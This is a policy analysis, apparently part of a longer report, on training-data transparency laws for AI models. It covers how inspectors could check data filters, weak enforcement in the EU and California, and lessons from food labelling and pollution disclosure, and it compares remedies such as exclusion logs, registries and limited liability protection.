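Only an inspector with access to the raw data and the code could check most of the exclusions that shape a model. The inspector could run a safety filter, read a sample of the pages it removed and estimate how many were harmless, without publishing a list that would help an attacker. The inspector could also find out whether a "quality" filter favored correct spelling or a resemblance to Wikipedia.

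Confirming that a filter removed everything it should have is harder, even with full access. Suppose an inspector reads 10,000 documents drawn at random from a corpus of 3.15 billion, the size of Olmo 3's final web mixture, and finds no bank statements. By a standard statistical rule, the inspector can be 95% confident that bank statements make up less than about 3 in 10,000 documents. The corpus could still contain up to about 945,000 of them. A targeted search would find many, but only those that resemble what the inspector searched for.

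Shen and colleagues point out a similar weakness in court-ordered inspections. An inspector without technical training might search for exact phrases and miss text that contains typing errors or has been paraphrased or translated. They also doubt that public agencies have enough AI experts to investigate misleading disclosures. American food labels are a discouraging precedent. In 1994, random samples showed that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the two agencies responsible gave up checking labels this way. The EU's AI Office will not check for particular works.

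An inspector also needs to know that the data on the developer's servers are the data the model was trained on. A signed log would help, because the inspector could compare the fingerprints in it with those of the files. But the inspector could not use the log or the files to recover data that the developer had deleted, as OpenAI did with its two collections of books, or to explain a threshold that an engineer had copied from another project years earlier. To investigate such cases, the inspector would need to read internal messages and question staff, much as the authors' lawyers did.

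Even this would miss some exclusions. If the crawler had never reached the garden shop's website, the developer would have no file to inspect and no decision to explain.

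## Whether disclosure changes what developers do

A developer could publish an accurate summary, have an inspector confirm it, and still exclude exactly the same data from its next model. But supporters of disclosure laws expect people to use the information to object, sue or choose another product, and they expect developers to respond.

### Three gaps in training data laws

Shen and colleagues describe three gaps that can stop a law from working this way. There is a specification gap when the law doesn't require the information its goal calls for, an enforcement gap when nobody makes companies disclose the required information accurately, and an impact gap when the published information doesn't change what companies do.

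Shen and colleagues studied specification by matching common goals with the least disclosure that would serve them. Someone who wants to know whether their name was in the training data needs to be able to query the data, but no current policy requires developers to allow this. An auditor who wants to know whether the data represent society needs a large random sample or the entire dataset, but the EU and California accept general descriptions. Even full access might not show whether the model treats people fairly, because a developer can give extra weight during training to groups that are scarce in the data.

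Enforcement is weakest in California. The state can seek up to $2,500 per violation under its Unfair Competition Law. A private person can sue only if they lost money because the developer failed to disclose something, and that is much harder to prove than that the developer used their work. They can win a court order or get their money back, but they can't collect penalties.

The EU's experience suggests that enforcement affects whether companies publish summaries. In January 2026, researchers could not find summaries from six leading developers. All six have published now that the AI Office can fine them, though some may just have needed more time.

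The impact gap can remain even if a law has the right goal and is strictly enforced. Shen and colleagues give the example of US home loans, where 50 disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers and fail to stop predatory lending. Customers also need an alternative, and a customer who objects to training on copyrighted news has none if every model that writes news well was trained on it.

Companies may also respond to disclosure requirements in unwanted ways. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to face a penalty for over-reporting than for under-reporting. A developer can protect itself similarly by writing that its data "may" include personal information, which tells readers very little.

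### What happened with food labels

Shen and colleagues use American food labels as a warning, citing the 48% error rate for vitamins in 1994 and only two court injunctions in ten years. The original record, a 2008 report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, is less bleak. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested 300 randomly chosen products in 1994 and another 300 in 1996:

| Result | 1994 | 1996 |
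|---|---|---|
| Nutrient values within the allowed range | 87% | 91% |
| Samples outside the range for vitamin A | 48% | 47% |
| Samples outside the range for vitamin C | 48% | 12% |
| Samples outside the range for iron | 32% | 31% |

Most of the values were therefore acceptable, and the 48% applied to vitamins A and C separately. Counting only the two injunctions also leaves out much of the FDA's work. Between 1998 and 2007, its actions led to 21 seizures. In the last six of those years, it sent 463 warning letters that covered labelling and refused about 15,000 imported product lines with labelling violations.

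But the FDA did no more random tests after the 1990s, citing limited resources. From 2001 to 2007, the number of food companies it oversaw rose from about 51,000 to more than 65,000, while the number it inspected fell slightly. GAO's *Nutrition Labeling* (1994) had warned from the start that laboratories would check relatively few labels.

Food labels can be fairly accurate under such light enforcement partly because outsiders can check them. Anyone can buy a jar of jam and send it to a laboratory, and a competitor that finds a false claim may be able to sue. Buying access to a chatbot doesn't let anyone check its developer's blocklist, so training data summaries probably need closer official checks than food labels do.

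### Trans fats and toxic chemicals

Labels can also change the product. US food labels have had to list trans fats, which are bad for the heart, since 1 January 2006. *Trends in Trans Fatty Acids Reformulations of US Supermarket and Brand-Name Foods* (Otite, Jacobson and colleagues, 2013) followed 270 products that contained at least half a gram of trans fat per serving in 2007. By 2011, manufacturers had reduced the trans fat in 66% of them, and the average across all 270 had fallen by 49%.

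A manufacturer may print "0 g" of trans fat on a label if a serving contains less than half a gram. Of the 146 products that got below this limit, half still contained partially hydrogenated oil, the main source of trans fat, including all seven doughnut products. Reductions in trans fat also slowed, from 30% in the first year to 3% in the last. The study began after the labelling rule took effect and had no unlabelled products for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of labels from that of local bans and bad publicity. The World Health Organization now recommends a legal limit on trans fats or a ban on partially hydrogenated oils, according to *A Practical Perspective on Confronting the Obesity Epidemic*.

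Training data rules have similar limits. A developer could avoid naming a public dataset by using little enough of it to stay under the EU's 3% disclosure threshold.

The design of a label matters too. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* reviewed 26 articles on whether labels led companies to change their recipes. The two studies of labels that only stated figures found no effect. All but one article found some effect from labels that interpreted the figures, for example with traffic-light colours. Interpretive labels don't always change what companies sell, though. New York City made chain restaurants put a warning icon beside very salty dishes. About a year later, the restaurants offered as many of these dishes as before, according to research described in *Changes in consumer purchasing patterns at New York City chain restaurants*.

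The AI Accountability Lab's grades also help readers interpret information, but a developer can improve its grade by describing the same filters more clearly. To give developers a reason to change the filters, a grade would have to cover something like the share of each language's text that the filters remove.

The best-known disclosure rule for pollution is the US Toxics Release Inventory, which has required factories to report their toxic emissions every year since the late 1980s. In *Information As Regulation*, Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most when the first reports were published went on to reduce their emissions more than others in their industry.

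Emissions fell sharply overall, but disclosure may have caused only part of the drop. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of oil refineries, concludes that people have overestimated the effect of the inventory and underestimated the effect of ordinary limits on other pollutants. Where disclosure did help, the most likely reason was that state and local governments used the data.

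Companies may also improve the published number without solving the problem behind it. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp found in *Information Disclosure Policy* that when states republished the raw data for local factories, the total weight of chemicals released fell, but the risk to health barely changed. Weight is a poor measure of danger because some chemicals are far more toxic than others. A count of documents removed from training data has the same weakness, because filtering out a small amount of political content could matter more than removing a billion fragments of text.

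Disclosure can weaken other kinds of oversight. Li (2019) found that regulators carried out significantly fewer Clean Air Act activities at factories that reported to the inventory. Developers could avoid scrutiny by completing the form well if the AI Office treated that as a reason to look less closely.

In at least one case, publishing a training dataset led its creator to exclude more material. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the open image dataset LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse material. LAION took the dataset offline, and in 2024 it released a new version without the links that it and its partners had identified. The researchers could find the links because LAION had published the dataset itself rather than only a high-level summary.

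### Why developers stay vague

*Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* reports that both companies and public-interest groups commonly cite the threat of litigation as a reason to share less about their datasets. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer might rationally accept the penalty for poor disclosure to avoid a much larger claim over copyright or privacy.

An example with mostly invented numbers shows how the choice might look. Suppose a developer has a turnover of $10 billion, and a candid summary would raise its chance of having to pay a $1.5 billion settlement, the amount Anthropic agreed to, by five percentage points. Suppose also that a vague summary carries a 20% chance of the maximum EU fine:

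| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Candid summary | 5% of $1.5 billion | $75 million |
| Vague summary in the EU | 20% of 3% of $10 billion | $60 million |
| Vague summary in California, one certain violation | 100% of $2,500 | $2,500 |

With these numbers, the developer saves money by staying vague even under the stricter law. California's total could be much higher if a court counted many violations, but reaching $75 million would take 30,000 of them.

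Legal risk explains secrecy about sources better than secrecy about filters, because nobody is likely to sue a developer for filtering out short pages. But explaining an exclusion can still create legal risk. A developer that says it removed a pirate library for legal reasons also admits that it once had the books and knew there was a problem. OpenAI's lawyers have fought to keep its reasons for deleting two book collections confidential.

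Developers also worry about competitors. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* notes that OpenAI published the composition of GPT-3's training data but nothing similar for GPT-4. In its GPT-4 report, quoted by IBM, OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reasons.

Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller of Open Future doubt that this fully explains the missing EU summaries. In December 2025 they suggested that developers were playing "a game of chicken", each waiting for another to publish first. They also suspected that companies did not want to reveal how similar their data are. If every leading developer trains on nearly all the public text it can get, complete summaries would list almost the same websites and expose no real trade secret. That is plausible for sources, but it doesn't resolve developers' concern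 about revealing their filters, because they can filter and weight the same raw pages very differently.

Now that the first summaries have been published, developers can read one another's before writing their own. They have little reason to reveal more than their rivals do unless a regulator or customer asks.

Some developers do reveal more. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argues that if small open projects can complete a good summary, well-funded companies can too. But ability is probably not the obstacle. Ai2 is a non-profit and Apertus a public project, so neither has to protect a lead over commercial rivals. IBM and NVIDIA are better evidence that a company can disclose a good deal and stay in business, although both earn most of their money from other products. No developer of the most capable models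 has published its filters, so nobody knows what it would lose by doing so.

Openness also attracts criticism. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* points out that journalists who want to examine the industry have to study the datasets of its more open members. The *Washington Post* analysed C4 because it could not get the data behind ChatGPT. After Google let others recreate C4, researchers spent years documenting the faults of its blocklist, while developers with secret filters avoided such scrutiny.

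### Whether reasons are more useful than lists

Orr would expect longer lists of data to change little, because the reasons behind data practices determine whose data a developer includes, whose interests it protects and who bears the harm. Orr compares current statements to what the legal scholar Evelyn Douek calls "transparency theater", in which companies comply for show.

The history of C4 supports this argument. A complete list of its pages would not show why the team borrowed the blocklist, and a critic needs to know the reason to propose something better. The argument is weaker for copyright, because authors covered by the Anthropic settlement could use the settlement's list of books to claim payment without knowing why Anthropic chose theirs.

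Published reasons might not be candid either. The C4 team member who called the filter "boneheaded" in an interview would have been very unlikely to write that in a legal disclosure. In *The Varieties and Limits of Transparency in U.S. Food Law*, Heinzerling (2014) advises shoppers to read a food label as a legal document, because lawyers have approved every word. A company's lawyers would probably review a statement of reasons the same way, and would accept "to improve quality" as a reason.

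A law could reduce this problem by requiring reasons that somebody could prove wrong. "Quality" alone is too vague to test. The benchmark scores that FineWeb-Edu's makers used to justify their threshold are better because anyone with the data and enough computing power can repeat the comparison. Critics can also dispute the choice of benchmarks, which is the kind of challenge Orr wants to make possible.

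How useful the reasons are depends on who reads them. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, recommend deciding first whom a disclosure is for and which decisions it should inform. The owner of the garden shop could do little after learning that a classifier favored encyclopedias. A Slovak company choosing a chatbot for its customers could do more, especially if the developer also published how much Slovak text it had removed. Researchers, journalists and regulators could do the most, because they can compare developers and put pressure on them. Shen and colleagues also recommend designing disclosures for such intermediaries, and the refinery study suggests that pollution reports had their effect through them.

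### The proposed remedies compared

Proposals for better disclosure differ in how much they would reveal about exclusions:

| Remedy | What it would add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Finer summaries | The absence of a named source from a named dataset | Filters and reasons stay hidden |
| A public registry | Easy comparison between developers | Vague answers stay vague |
| A log of major exclusions | Rules, amounts removed and reasons | The reasons may be evasive |
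| Confidential access for auditors | A check on the data and code | The public has to trust the auditors |
| Protection from liability | More candid explanations | Rightsholders may lose evidence |

Most current proposals ask for finer summaries. In *Policy Questions Blog 1*, Hugging Face suggests that developers should at least disclose which sources went into which dataset, but acknowledges that this would not be enough for full accountability. Geist's *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (2026) calls for disclosure of the works in training data. *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* (2026) proposes building data transparency into copyright law. These proposals would help people find out whether developers used their work, but would be less useful to someone whose page a quality filter removed.

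A registry of developers' summaries would be cheap. Shen and colleagues recommend putting them all on a single website, and volunteers have already begun to collect the EU forms. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* describes turning these forms into a small dataset so that people can compare them. An official registry would also preserve old versions, which would show when a developer changed its summary.

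A log of major exclusions would come closest to what Orr wants. If someone at the company had to sign for each major rule, the developer could publish most of that record, along with the share of text removed in each language and the effect on the model. Any company that tests its filters already has most of this information. Leaving out exact thresholds and dangerous terms would address much of the objection about trade secrets and much of the one about safety.

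An auditor could then compare the public log with the code and with samples of the removed text. A policy brief for the Virginia General Assembly lists oversight and auditing bodies, researchers and the public among those who might examine training data. FDA inspectors have lacked the resources for regular checks. Random audits of a few filters a year would be more realistic than full inspections, and developers would not know in advance which filters an auditor would choose. Heinzerling's warning about industry capture also applies, particularly if developers choose and pay their own auditors.

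Of these remedies, only protection from liability directly reduces the cost of being candid. In the example above, it could remove most of the $75 million risk and make the candid summary the cheaper choice. But broad protection would be unfair to authors, because a developer could escape a claim by admitting what it did. In the United States, Congress would also have to enact the protection, since a state can't excuse companies from federal copyright law.

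A narrower rule could protect only a developer's published explanation of why it removed a source. Authors could still sue over the copying and demand internal documents, but they could not use that explanation to prove wrongdoing. US courts already treat repairs similarly. If a shop mends a broken step after a customer falls, the customer generally can't use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent, because allowing that would discourage repairs. Developers would have less to fear from explaining what they removed, though they would still have reasons to be vague about the sources they kept.
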